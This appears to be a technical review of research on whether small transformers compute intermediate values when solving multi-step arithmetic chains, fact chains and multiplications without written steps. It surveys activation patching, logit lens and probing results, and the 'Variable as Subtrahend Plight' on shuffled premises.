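# Multi-Step Arithmetic and Composition Without Written Steps: What Transformers Learn in Controlled Training

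## The problems, and how to tell calculation from guessing

A large language model can answer a multi-step question by writing out the steps before the answer or by writing only the answer. The written steps are called a chain of thought, and answering without them is called implicit reasoning. In implicit reasoning, any intermediate results exist only as numbers inside the network, so a reader of the output cannot see them.

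It is hard to find out whether such intermediate results exist in a commercial model, because few people outside the company know what text it was trained on, and a right answer may be a memorized one. Some researchers therefore train small models of the same type, called transformers, on artificial problems and require the answer with no working. The problems are chains of additions and subtractions, chains of invented facts, and multiplications of long numbers. The researchers want to know whether the model computes the intermediate values and uses them, or answers by a rule that happens to work on the kind of problem it was trained on. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, since both kinds of model can score 100% on an easy test.

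### How a transformer gets from a question to an answer

Before a transformer processes text, software cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. One Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer's first operation, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one layer at a time. The version of GPT-2 used in much of this research has 12 layers.

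Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text by reading from the vectors at some tokens and writing to the vector at another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector at any point is the original embedding plus all the layer outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel through which early layers pass results to later ones. Its content at one layer and one position is a hidden state. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The computation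 from embedding to logits is called a forward pass.

Within a pass, each position can read from itself and earlier positions, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. The top layer's result can return to the lower layers only as an output token, which the software appends to the input before running the whole network again. This is why writing a step helps. If a model writes "b = 18" before computing c, the value 18 enters the next pass at the bottom layer, and all 12 layers are available for the rest of the calculation. A model that must answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into the layers of one pass.

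In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to keep a running product of elements from A5, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects, where the order of multiplication matters. The models wrote no steps, but training gave them the correct running product as a target at every position. They kept the product right for about 8 elements with 2 layers, about 30 with 4, and about 110 with 8. Models that wrote each running product as a token were right at every length tested, up to 128. Depth therefore limits how many elements a model can multiply without writing steps, but a 4-layer model can only reach 30 by combining several elements at once, so the limit is higher than one step per layer.

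Two theoretical results limit what a transformer can compute without written steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve if it writes T steps, but only a much narrower class if it writes none. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. Between one token and the next, the smallest model can carry out at most 4,490 elementary operations in sequence, such as adding two numbers, and the 27-billion-parameter version at most 11,662. These are upper bounds on what the architecture permits, not estimates of how many steps of an actual problem a model will learn to carry out between tokens.

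### One multiplication under three kinds of training

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, use 12 × 34 = 408 to show how three training regimes differ. Their models read and write numbers with the units digit first, which makes the digits easier to predict. The question becomes 2 1 × 4 3 and the answer 8 0 4. Long multiplication splits the problem into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, or 8 4 and 0 6 3 when reversed.

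| Regime | Text the model trains on | What it writes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain of thought | 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| No-CoT training | 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 0 4 | 8 0 4 |
| Implicit chain of thought | the full working at first, then less and less of it, and finally 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 0 4 | 8 0 4 |

The table shows one way to train a model to use an implicit chain of thought, which is to delete the written steps gradually. An earlier method trained the model to imitate the hidden states of a second model that did write its steps. No-CoT and implicit-CoT models look the same in use because both answer directly, and they differ only in how they were trained.

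Deng and colleagues point out that written steps show a model during training how the task breaks into parts, and serve as a scratchpad when it answers. Implicit chain of thought keeps only the first benefit. If a no-CoT model fails on a task where an implicit-CoT model with the same layers succeeds, as happens with multiplication, the layers were evidently sufficient, and no-CoT training failed to find a way to use them.

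### Three families of problems

The arithmetic chains come from Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. In a typical problem, a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a and c = 4 + b, and the model must find c. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that numbers run from 0 to 22 and wrap around at either end. So a is 8, b is 3 − 8 = −5, which wraps around to 18, and c is 4 + 18 = 22. Working modulo 23 keeps every value small enough to be a single token and avoids the separate difficulty of large numbers.

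Each equation in such a problem is a premise. A template fixes the numbers and operators but leaves the letters open. In b = 3 − a, the letter a is called a subtrahend variable because it is subtracted, and a quarter of the steps in the original data have this form. Lin and colleagues generated 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, as well as every possible one-step problem, and filled each training template with two different sets of letters. They drew the letters at random so that alphabetical order would not reveal the order of calculation.

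Questions about invented facts test the same ability. Suppose the training text states in one place that Orla's teacher is Benk, and in another that Benk's landlord is Tamsin. These are atomic facts. "Who is the landlord of Orla's teacher?" is a two-hop question because it chains two facts, and a k-hop question chains k. The answer is an inferred fact, and Benk, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. An equation chain includes everything the model needs in the question, whereas these facts are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The model must retrieve Benk from the first fact, then use Benk to retrieve the second.

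Multiplication is harder to lay out as a single line of steps, because a digit of the answer can depend on many products of digits and on carries from lower places. In the format of Deng and colleagues, the written working takes 46 tokens for two four-digit numbers and 246 for two nine-digit numbers. A model that answers directly still produces the answer one digit at a time, with one forward pass per digit. It can use the digits it has already produced, but it cannot write down partial products.

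Programs generate the data in all three families, so the experimenter knows exactly which problems the model has seen. For example, the training set of Deng and colleagues has 808,000 examples, which cover at most about one per cent of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. Experimenters don't have this control when they use real facts. A model may link a singer to her husband's birthplace because web pages mention the two together, without ever identifying the husband. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports work on large language models in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed questions that could be answered through such direct associations.

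Training from scratch closes the remaining gap, since a network that starts from random weights has had no earlier training. Lin and colleagues train their main model this way. Deng and colleagues start from a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, so their control is weaker in principle, though that text is unlikely to have contained many nine-digit products. All this control makes the experiments less realistic. Toy models may differ from commercial ones in architecture, training objective, data and size, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, and a mechanism found in a toy model needs separate evidence before anyone assumes that a commercial model has it too.

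Controlling the training data also lets researchers define precisely which test items are familiar and which are unfamiliar. In-distribution (ID) items are generated the same way as the training items, while out-of-distribution (OOD) items differ in some stated way. That difference varies between studies, so the OOD label means little unless the difference is known. Lin and colleagues count problems of up to five steps as ID and problems of six or seven steps as OOD. In studies that use invented facts, an OOD item usually involves a fact that the model learned in isolation and never saw as part of a chain.

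Even on an ID test, a correct answer may not show that the model calculated every step. Suppose the training set contains f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f, and the test asks for a = 1 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = b + 5. A model could remember the value of the second variable and calculate only the last step. Lin and colleagues therefore excluded test templates whose earlier steps, beyond the first, repeat those of a training template.

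### Four ways to arrive at the right answer

In the chain a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, the value of c is 9. A model might output 9 because it memorized the answer from a training example with the same template, perhaps with different letters. Or it might use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on many familiar inputs but is wrong for the task in general. One such rule ignores the variables and combines the numbers using the signs in front of them, giving 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is changed to b = 3 − a, a rule that ignores the order of subtraction still gives 9, but the correct answer is −1, or 22 in arithmetic modulo 23.

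In serial computation, the method a textbook would teach, the model calculates a, uses a to calculate b, and uses b to calculate c.

There is also a correct method that skips the intermediate values, and it complicates the whole inquiry. Every step of an equation chain either keeps the sign of the previous result or, where the variable is a subtrahend, flips it. Write n₁ for the value of the first equation, n₂, n₃ and so on for the signed numbers in the later ones, and s for +1 or −1 according to whether a step keeps or flips. For three steps the answer is then

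n₃ + s₃n₂ + s₃s₂n₁ (modulo 23).

For a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b, this gives 4 + 3 − 8 = −1, which is 22 modulo 23, the correct answer. The calculation never uses the value of b. The model only needs to count how many sign flips come after each number and then add up the signed numbers. This is called a parallel solution because the model can handle all the numbers at the same time.

Parallel solutions are common. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can simulate any finite-state process in a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and many such processes in a fixed number of layers. Telling whether a count is odd or even takes a single layer, because attention can total the count and the MLP can check the remainder. They call these solutions "shortcuts", which can be confusing because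 the word more often means a rule that fails in some cases. In their experiments, shallow transformers learned parallel solutions under ordinary training.

A model may fail to learn a parallel solution even when one exists. In experiments by He and colleagues, models that answered without written steps kept full accuracy on sequences of 128 additions modulo 60, where order does not matter. On another group, for which a fixed number of layers is also enough in theory, their accuracy was only a quarter. He and colleagues attribute this to training that did not find the solution.

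The four methods make different predictions, at least in their pure forms:

| Method | New template, familiar length | Longer chain | Replacing the hidden state that ought to hold b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | fails | fails | no orderly effect, since no such state exists |
| Shortcut | right only where the rule happens to fit | right only where the rule happens to fit | the answer follows the raw numbers, not b |
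| Parallel solution | right | right in principle, often wrong after ordinary training | no single state need carry b |
| Serial computation | right | right until the layers run out | the answer changes as though b had the other value |

Testing on new templates quickly exposes recall. A model that uses a shortcut can still score well on them if the shortcut works for most of the test problems. Grouping the problems by the feature that should break the shortcut, here the number of subtrahend variables, and scoring each group separately addresses this. An average over all problems can hide a group on which the model fails completely.

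Testing a model on longer chains does not reliably show whether it works serially or in parallel. A serial model fails when a chain requires more layers than the model has, but Liu and colleagues found that parallel solutions also generalized poorly to lengths absent from training. A drop in accuracy at six or seven steps is therefore compatible with either. Accuracy cannot distinguish a perfect serial model from a perfect parallel one, because they give the same answers, so telling them apart requires examining their internal computations.

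### Reading and replacing hidden states

Activation patching is the most direct way of doing so. It replaces a hidden state from one run with the corresponding state from another and measures what happens to the answer. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of problems that differ in one number:

- original: a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, with the answer 1
- altered: a = 6 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, with the answer 19

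The method takes three forward passes. The clean run processes the original problem, and the corrupted run processes the altered one; the experimenter saves the hidden states of both. The patched run processes the original problem again, except that at one chosen place, say layer 5 at the end of the second equation, the experimenter inserts the state from the corrupted run. If the later layers depend on what that state carries, the model's preference for the right answer should weaken. The patching effect (PE) measures by how much:

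PE = (Logit_clean(r) − Logit_patched(r)) / Logit_clean(r)

Here r is the correct answer to the original problem. If its logit is 20 in the clean run and 5 in the patched run, PE is 0.75; if the patch makes no difference, PE is 0. Repeating this for every layer and position maps which ones matter. The map is more trustworthy than any individual PE value, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. A logit of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a PE of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the calculation went through that state.

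Lin and colleagues compared this measure with two alternatives and found no significant difference in the maps. They kept it partly because it still works when both problems have the same answer. This is useful because the numbers can change while an intermediate value stays the same. For example, b is 12 in both "a = 6 + 2, b = a + 4" and "a = 6 + 1, b = a + 5". In a serial model, every state that carries only the finished value of b should be interchangeable between the two problems. A model that combines the raw numbers directly has no such state, and a patch that swaps some of the numbers but not others should disturb its answer.

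Patching results can be misread. Inserting corrupted states into a clean run shows what breaks the behaviour, while inserting clean states into a corrupted run shows what restores it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats these as separate questions that need separate experiments. A patch may have no effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that single patches had only marginal effects in their model trained from scratch, so they replaced blocks of two layers by two tokens. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of measure and corruption can change the interpretation, and suspected that some corruptions put a model into states it would never otherwise enter. Changing one number in an equation should be less likely to do this, since the altered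 problem is as ordinary as the original.

Two other methods read hidden states without changing them. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's final step early. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it for a model that computes its output probabilities as Softmax(LN(h)W), where h is the state after the last layer, LN is a rescaling and W is the unembedding matrix. The lens replaces h with the state from an earlier layer, which shows which token the model would favour if it stopped there. If the lens shows 18 at the end of b = 3 − a, several layers before the answer forms, that is good but inconclusive evidence that the model has worked out b. Later layers may overwrite the token, and a value the model relies on may never rank first, as Lincroft and colleagues warn.

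A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes the basic form, logistic regression, which multiplies the state by learned weights, sums the results, and converts the sum into the probability that some piece of information is present. To read a value modulo 23, researchers train 23 sets of weights, one for each possible value, and take the value with the highest score. A probe doesn't have to use the model's output vocabulary, so it can find values that the logit lens misses.

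A linear probe's success is ambiguous because the probe may have done the addition itself. Suppose a hidden state holds the number x as a strength along one direction and y as a strength along another. A linear probe can learn to give each candidate answer k the score 2k(x + y) − k², because for any fixed k this is a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant. The score is highest where k equals x + y, so if the state holds 6 and 2, the probe outputs 8 even if the network never adds them.

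Even when a model has computed a value, it may not use it in the answer. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity of a two-hop question but often failed to apply it to the second hop. A probe would have detected the entity without revealing the failure. To show that a model uses a value, researchers need to change the value with a patch and check that the answer changes with it.

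## How a model computes a chain when the premises come in order

When each equation in a chain comes directly after the one it depends on, a small transformer can learn to work through the chain one step at a time without writing the steps down. Lin and colleagues showed this in their first experiment, mostly by replacing hidden states.

### Training data and scores

Each equation after the first combines the previous variable with one new number. The program that writes the problems makes two random choices with equal odds: whether to use plus or minus, and whether to put the variable before or after the operator. If the numbers run from 0 to 22, there are 23 × 23 × 2 = 1,058 possible first equations and 23 × 2 × 2 = 92 possible forms for each later one. That makes 97,336 two-step templates and about 76 billion five-step templates.

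The training set consists of the 25,000 templates at each of these lengths and the one-step problems, each written with two sets of letters, for a total of about 202,000 problems. It covers only one in three million of the five-step templates, far too few for a model to score well on new ones by recall, but it includes the answers to about a quarter of all two-step templates. Without the filter that keeps the opening steps of training templates out of the test set, many longer test problems would have begun with two steps whose result the model had already seen.

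When each template appeared with only one set of letters, the model failed on new problems and even on training templates with the letters changed. Adjusting the learning rate and weight decay did not help. With two sets, it solved both kinds of problem. One plausible reason is that a single set lets the model memorize which answer goes with which letters. Five different letters can be ordered in nearly eight million ways, so a sequence almost always identifies one template. But the second set also doubles the number of examples, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

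Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights, replacing its standard position embeddings with rotary ones. The standard GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so a chain longer than any in training would reach positions whose vectors had never been trained. Rotary embeddings instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position, so position affects the match between two tokens only through the distance between them. A distance of six tokens therefore has the same effect in the seventh equation as in the second.

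The trained model answered every test problem of up to five steps correctly. On six steps, a length not in its training data, it scored 99%, and on seven steps nearly 90%, where guessing would give about 4%. Its accuracy on seven-step problems also changed little with the number of subtrahend variables. A model that ignored the order of subtraction would have done much worse on problems with many such variables, so this result rules out that shortcut. It doesn't rule out the parallel solution, because that works equally well with any number of subtrahend variables.

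### Where each value forms

Given the chain a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, a serial model would compute 10 at the end of the first equation. At the end of the second, attention in deeper layers would fetch the 10, and the model would add 5 to get 15. At the end of the third, in still deeper layers, it would fetch the 15 and add 1 to get 16.

Lin and colleagues first traced how information moves through the model by changing one number in the first equation and mapping the patching effects over 100 problems. The patches with large effects clustered at the ends of the equations and lay deeper in the network for each later equation, forming a diagonal on the map. Changing the first operator instead of the first number gave the same diagonal. If the model had sent every number directly to the final position, patches at the end of the second equation would not have affected the first number's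 influence.

The diagonal shows where information travels, but it doesn't identify the information. The state at the end of the second equation might hold 15, or it might hold 4, 6 and 5 separately for later layers to add. To find out, the researchers compared two ways of altering the same problem:

| Problem | a | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d | 10 | 15 | 16 |
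| Altered, same d: a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, c = 1 + d | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Altered, different d: a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, c = 1 + d | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Suppose a patch copies the state at the end of the second equation from the same-d problem into the original. In a shallow layer, before the model has retrieved the value of a, that state carries only the number to be added, which is 10 instead of the original's 5. Since a is still 10 in the original, d becomes 20, and the model's preference for 16 should weaken. In a deeper layer, after the addition, the state carries 15 in both problems, so the patch should change little.

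The patching effect faded between the second and third equations when d stayed the same, but remained strong there when d changed. The different-d problem is an essential control because a patch can also have no effect when the model no longer uses the patched state. The strong effect in the control shows that later layers still used that state.

Patching can test this in a way that probing cannot. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained 10-layer transformers to find the digit at place D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B^D, drops the fraction and takes the remainder modulo B. Linear probes recovered the quotient almost perfectly from the states at the token for D, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then replaced what the output positions read from that token with what they would have read in a different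 problem. The answer never changed when the other problem had a different N or B, but when it had a different D, the model gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the output positions could not have been using the quotient from that token. The intermediate values were also substantially decodable from networks with random weights, so part of the probes' success did not depend on training.

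A related difficulty is that hidden states carry traces of almost everything in the input. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) varied single tokens in questions to four language models and found a trace of each one at the last position of the question, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A state can therefore change whenever 6 or 5 changes, even if it doesn't contain their combined result. The same-d problem deals with this well, because copies of the raw numbers would differ between the two problems. Lin and colleagues describe the remaining effect as minor, so the model may still use the raw numbers to some extent. Their maps show changes in logits, not how often a patch made the model output 10 instead of 16.

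A further experiment limited how far back attention could reach. Each equation takes six tokens, counting the comma, so with a window of six, the token at the end of an equation can attend only to that equation. Under this limit, the model could no longer solve any five-step problems. Accuracy recovered rapidly once the window reached into the previous equation. The failure alone is hard to interpret because the model wasn't trained with this restriction, which could harm it in several ways. In principle, information could still have moved five tokens per layer, which over 12 layers is more than the length of the chain. The recovery is more informative because it shows that the end of the fifth equation doesn't need to attend directly to the first equation, as long as it can attend to the fourth.

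Lin and colleagues also patched the outputs of attention and of the MLPs separately. Attention mattered most in the middle layers, and the MLPs in the early and final ones. They suggest that early MLPs strengthen the features of numbers and operators, attention carries results from one equation to the next, and the last MLPs raise the probability of the right answer. This account doesn't identify which component adds the numbers or wraps the total around at 23.

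### What the fixed order leaves out

In an ordered chain, the variable on the right side of each equation is always the result of the previous equation. A model can therefore treat d = a + 5 as "add 5 to the last result" without checking that the letter is a. It still has to distinguish a variable before a minus sign from one after it, since d = a − 5 and d = 5 − a give different values.

Lin and colleagues recognize this, and explain that the model doesn't need to track variables when the order is fixed. Their title calls implicit reasoning "reasoning through shortcuts", which fits this first experiment in only one respect. The arithmetic is serial, but if the model ignores the names, its rule for finding the next input is a shortcut, because "use the last result" works for every chain in the data but not for equation chains in general. A problem that used a again in an equation after d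 would show whether the model reads the letters. The data contain no such problems, though accuracy falls sharply when the equations in the training data are shuffled.

### A model that looks up each link by name

Another small transformer did learn to find its next input by name. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a 6-layer model with 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer to find paths through trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and each node except the root has one parent and at most two children. The input lists the parent-child links in shuffled order, then the goal, which is a node with no children, and finally the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal.

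The model outputs a sequence of nodes, but it must determine which branch leads to the goal before it can output the first node after the root. After training on 150,000 of about 10²⁰ possible trees, it gave the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The model starts at the goal and climbs toward the root. Each node has only one parent, so climbing never requires a choice between branches, as going down from the root would. The first layer copies the name of each parent to the position of its child, so that a single position holds the whole link. It also copies the goal to the last position in the input. In the second layer, attention at the last position finds the link whose child is the goal and copies its parent. The third layer finds that parent's parent, and so on. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do this deduction heads. Layers two to six can each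 climb one level, so together they can climb five.

Their main evidence comes from causal scrubbing, which swaps a component's output between two inputs for which it should represent the same thing if the hypothesis is right. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node, however much they otherwise differ. This applies the logic of the same-d problem layer by layer. When the researchers made these swaps for each head, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links.

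On longer paths the model runs out of layers, so it also climbs from several other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths at positions whose tokens carry nothing useful, such as commas. Much of this happens before the goal appears in the input. The last layers then join a stored partial path to the path from the goal. Replacing the stored partial paths had no effect when the full path had up to four links, little effect at five and a significant effect beyond that. The model also has a fallback that raises the score of any child of the current node that has children of its own. This is a useful guess because a node without children can't lead any further.

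A transformer can follow a chain of links by name through a shuffled list in a single forward pass. This task is easier than equation chains in that every step is the same operation, finding a name and copying its partner, with no arithmetic. The input format may also help, since each node has different tokens for its roles as parent and child. The model trained on shuffled lists, but the detailed analysis covers only lists that start at the tips and end at the root. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs that the model uses similar mechanisms, with small variations, for other orders.

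### Combining steps before the starting value is known

Another correct method for equation chains is to combine neighbouring steps first. For example, applying "add 5" and then "subtract the result from 3" to an unknown x gives 3 − (x + 5) = −2 − x. The two steps are equivalent to the single step "subtract from −2", which a model can compute before it has the value of x. Any two steps in the problems of Lin and colleagues combine in this way, because each one either keeps or flips the sign and then adds a constant. Modulo 23 there are 46 such steps, which form a dihedral group.

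There are only six modulo 3, and they correspond exactly to the six ways of rearranging three objects. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied both this group, S3, and S5, the 120 rearrangements of five objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and trained models on 90% of them to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text.

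Li and colleagues found that the hidden states of some models matched an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then the pairs into fours, then the fours into eights. After seven layers, a position can hold the combined effect of 128 steps. A twelve-layer model can therefore handle 100 rearrangements, which it could not do at one per layer. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. In one experiment, they changed the first rearrangement and then restored the original hidden states from the beginning of the sequence up to a chosen point. The stretch they had to restore to recover the right answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the number of steps combined. The proportion of results that probes decoded correctly also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

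Other models computed one part of the answer, its parity, separately. A rearrangement is odd or even depending on how many two-object swaps it takes to produce, and the parity of a whole sequence depends only on how many odd rearrangements it contains. These models computed parity in early layers, with attention heads that focused on the odd rearrangements, and found the rest of the answer by combining steps in groups. They generally performed worse on long sequences than the purely associative models. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned, and GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. For S3, another method needs only a fixed number of layers for any sequence length, but no model learned it in full.

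The two studies therefore found different methods for closely related arithmetic. The difference probably doesn't come from misreading the patching maps, because in the doubling scheme the first number's influence on the final result would skip some of the equations in between, whereas Lin and colleagues found it passing through the end of each one. Chain length could explain the difference. Twelve layers are enough to compute five steps one at a time, so training can succeed without a faster method, but they are not enough for 100 steps. The training targets also differed. The permutation models were given the correct result after every step, while the equation models were given only the final answer.

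Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives indirect evidence about the effect of length. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 rearrangements of each sequence, which 12 layers could handle serially, and then extended the training to 25, 50 and 100. Two of the models ended up with the associative method and three with the parity variant. Starting with short sequences therefore did not commit the models to a serial method. They may still have used one when the sequences were short, since they were classified at the end of training.

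## What changes when the premises are shuffled

In an ordered chain, a model can get the value each equation needs from the equation just before it. Shuffling the equations removes that option. Lin and colleagues trained a model on shuffled problems, and it failed on most of the long ones. A short shuffled problem might read c = 4 + b, a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a. To solve it one step at a time, a model has to match letters to find the equation that defines each variable. It also can't compute c right after reading c = 4 + b, because it can attend only to earlier text and the equations for a and b come later.

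### Accuracy after shuffled training

Lin and colleagues reused the templates of their first experiment, shuffled the equations and left the question at the end. A five-step template has 120 possible orders. In preliminary runs, a 24-layer GPT-2 trained on every order of every template, 7.6 million examples in total, overfit quickly and barely improved on new problems. The researchers therefore limited each template to five randomly chosen orders, for a total of about 850,000 examples.

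They then trained the 12-layer model from random weights and tested it on problems in forward, reverse and random order. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.04.

| Steps in the problem | Forward order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The same architecture had scored 100% on five-step problems after training on ordered premises. The model trained on shuffled premises did badly even on problems in forward order, so the difficulty lies in what it learned and not only in the order of the test premises.

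Grouping the problems by the number of subtrahend variables shows where the errors are. These are the forward-order scores, each from 100 problems:

| Length | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.35 | – | – |
| 4 steps | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.12 | – |
| 5 steps | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The other orders gave the same pattern with mostly lower scores. In reverse order, for example, accuracy was 0.15 on three-step problems with two subtrahend variables. About a third of five-step problems have no subtrahend variable, and these account for roughly three quarters of the model's correct answers at that length. Few groups of problems therefore score close to the overall accuracy of about 0.4. Lin and colleagues call the failure on problems with subtrahend variables the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight".

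### How well chaining fits the errors

They attribute this to the shortcut described earlier, in which the model chains the numbers together without working out the variables. For a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b, it gives 9 instead of 22. Addition gives the same total in any order, which would explain why forward, reverse and random problems were about equally hard.

This explanation makes a numerical prediction that can be tested against the scores. In the last equation with a subtrahend variable, chaining subtracts a number that the correct calculation adds, so the two answers differ by twice that number plus an amount that doesn't depend on it. If the numbers are evenly spread from 0 to 22, this difference is equally likely to be any of the 23 possible values. Chaining would then be right by luck in 1 in 23 problems, or about 4%, however many subtrahend variables the problem has.

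The five-step problems with two or more subtrahend variables fit this prediction closely, but the shorter problems don't. The model solved every two-step problem in the test, although about a quarter of such problems have a subtrahend variable, and it scored 0.83 on three-step problems with one subtrahend variable. In those three-step problems, the variable is equally likely to be in the second or the third equation. A model that could handle it in only one of these places would score about 0.52, so this model must often have handled it in both.

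Chaining thus describes the model's behaviour well on long chains, but the model has some other method that works on short ones. Its wrong answers would test this more directly, since a model that chains should answer 9 in the example above, not some other wrong number. Lin and colleagues report how often the model was right but not which wrong answers it gave.

### A correct sum with the signs left out

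Lin and colleagues argue that once a variable is a subtrahend, a model can no longer combine the numbers directly and has to compute the intermediate results in sequence. The parallel solution described earlier is a counterexample. Let c₁ be the value of the first equation and cᵢ the new number in each later step, with its sign. Let sᵢ be −1 if the variable in step i is a subtrahend and +1 otherwise. For a chain of any length k, the answer is then

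vₖ = cₖ + sₖcₖ₋₁ + sₖsₖ₋₁cₖ₋₂ + … + (sₖsₖ₋₁…s₂)c₁ (modulo 23).

The paper by Lin and colleagues doesn't contain this formula, but it follows directly from the form of their problems.

In a forward-order problem, the position that holds a number can't see the equations after it, but the model can get around this. Let Pⱼ be the product of the signs up to step j, with P₁ = 1. Because every sign is +1 or −1, the product of the signs after step j equals PₖPⱼ, and the formula becomes

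vₖ = Pₖ(P₁c₁ + P₂c₂ + … + Pₖcₖ).

Each equation's position can compute its own P from the text so far, and the last position can add up the products Pᵢcᵢ and multiply the sum by Pₖ. In the example, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 8, 3 and 4, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are 1, −1 and −1. The sum is 8 − 3 − 4 = 1, and multiplying by P₃ gives −1.

Liu and colleagues proved that many processes have fixed-depth solutions, and these have a similar structure. They split a process into simple parts and connect them so that one part's output controls the next. Some parts count modulo a fixed number, while others store a value until something resets it. In the equation chains, a counter that tracks odd and even controls another that counts modulo 23.

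Transformers can learn to solve problems of this kind under favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues trained models on D8, a small group related to the one the equation steps form, and the best reached 100% accuracy even though the training targets revealed only part of the state. Those models received the steps in order with a target after each one, whereas the equation model has only one target per problem. In a separate test on S5, the harder group of rearrangements of five objects, the transformers became less accurate as the researchers hid more of the targets, but an LSTM, a network that processes its input one item at a time, did not.

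If no variable is a subtrahend, every sign is +1 and the formula is the sum of the signed numbers. Chaining computes that sum, so it is the parallel solution without the sign changes. Liu and colleagues observe that a partly learned parallel solution can behave like a shortcut in the usual sense, and chaining looks like an example. Serial computation and the full parallel solution would both give the right answer with any number of subtrahend variables. The 12-layer model collapses on long chains, so it learned neither in general form.

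Shuffling makes the signs much harder to find than the sum. A model can add the signed numbers without knowing the order of the equations, but to find the signs it has to reconstruct that order from the letters. Training also rewards chaining, which gives the right answer on nearly half of the multi-step training examples. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the training signal weakens as a model has to consider more inputs jointly, and that the number of these inputs grows with the depth of the reasoning when the model has to answer in one step. With subtrahend variables, the effect of the first number depends on the form of every later equation, so the signal for learning the signs may be weakest on the longest chains.

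### Larger models, more data and rare problems

Some of the evidence in the appendices by Lin and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the models only chain numbers. Doubling the depth to 24 layers did not help when training started from random weights. Starting the 24-layer model from the weights of a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text helped a great deal. The researchers also tried more templates, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer language model with 1.5 billion parameters. These are scores on five-step problems by number of subtrahend variables:

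| Model and training templates | Test order | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained 24-layer GPT-2, 25,000 per length | Forward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Same | Random | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Same | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Pretrained 24-layer GPT-2, 50,000 per length | Forward | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
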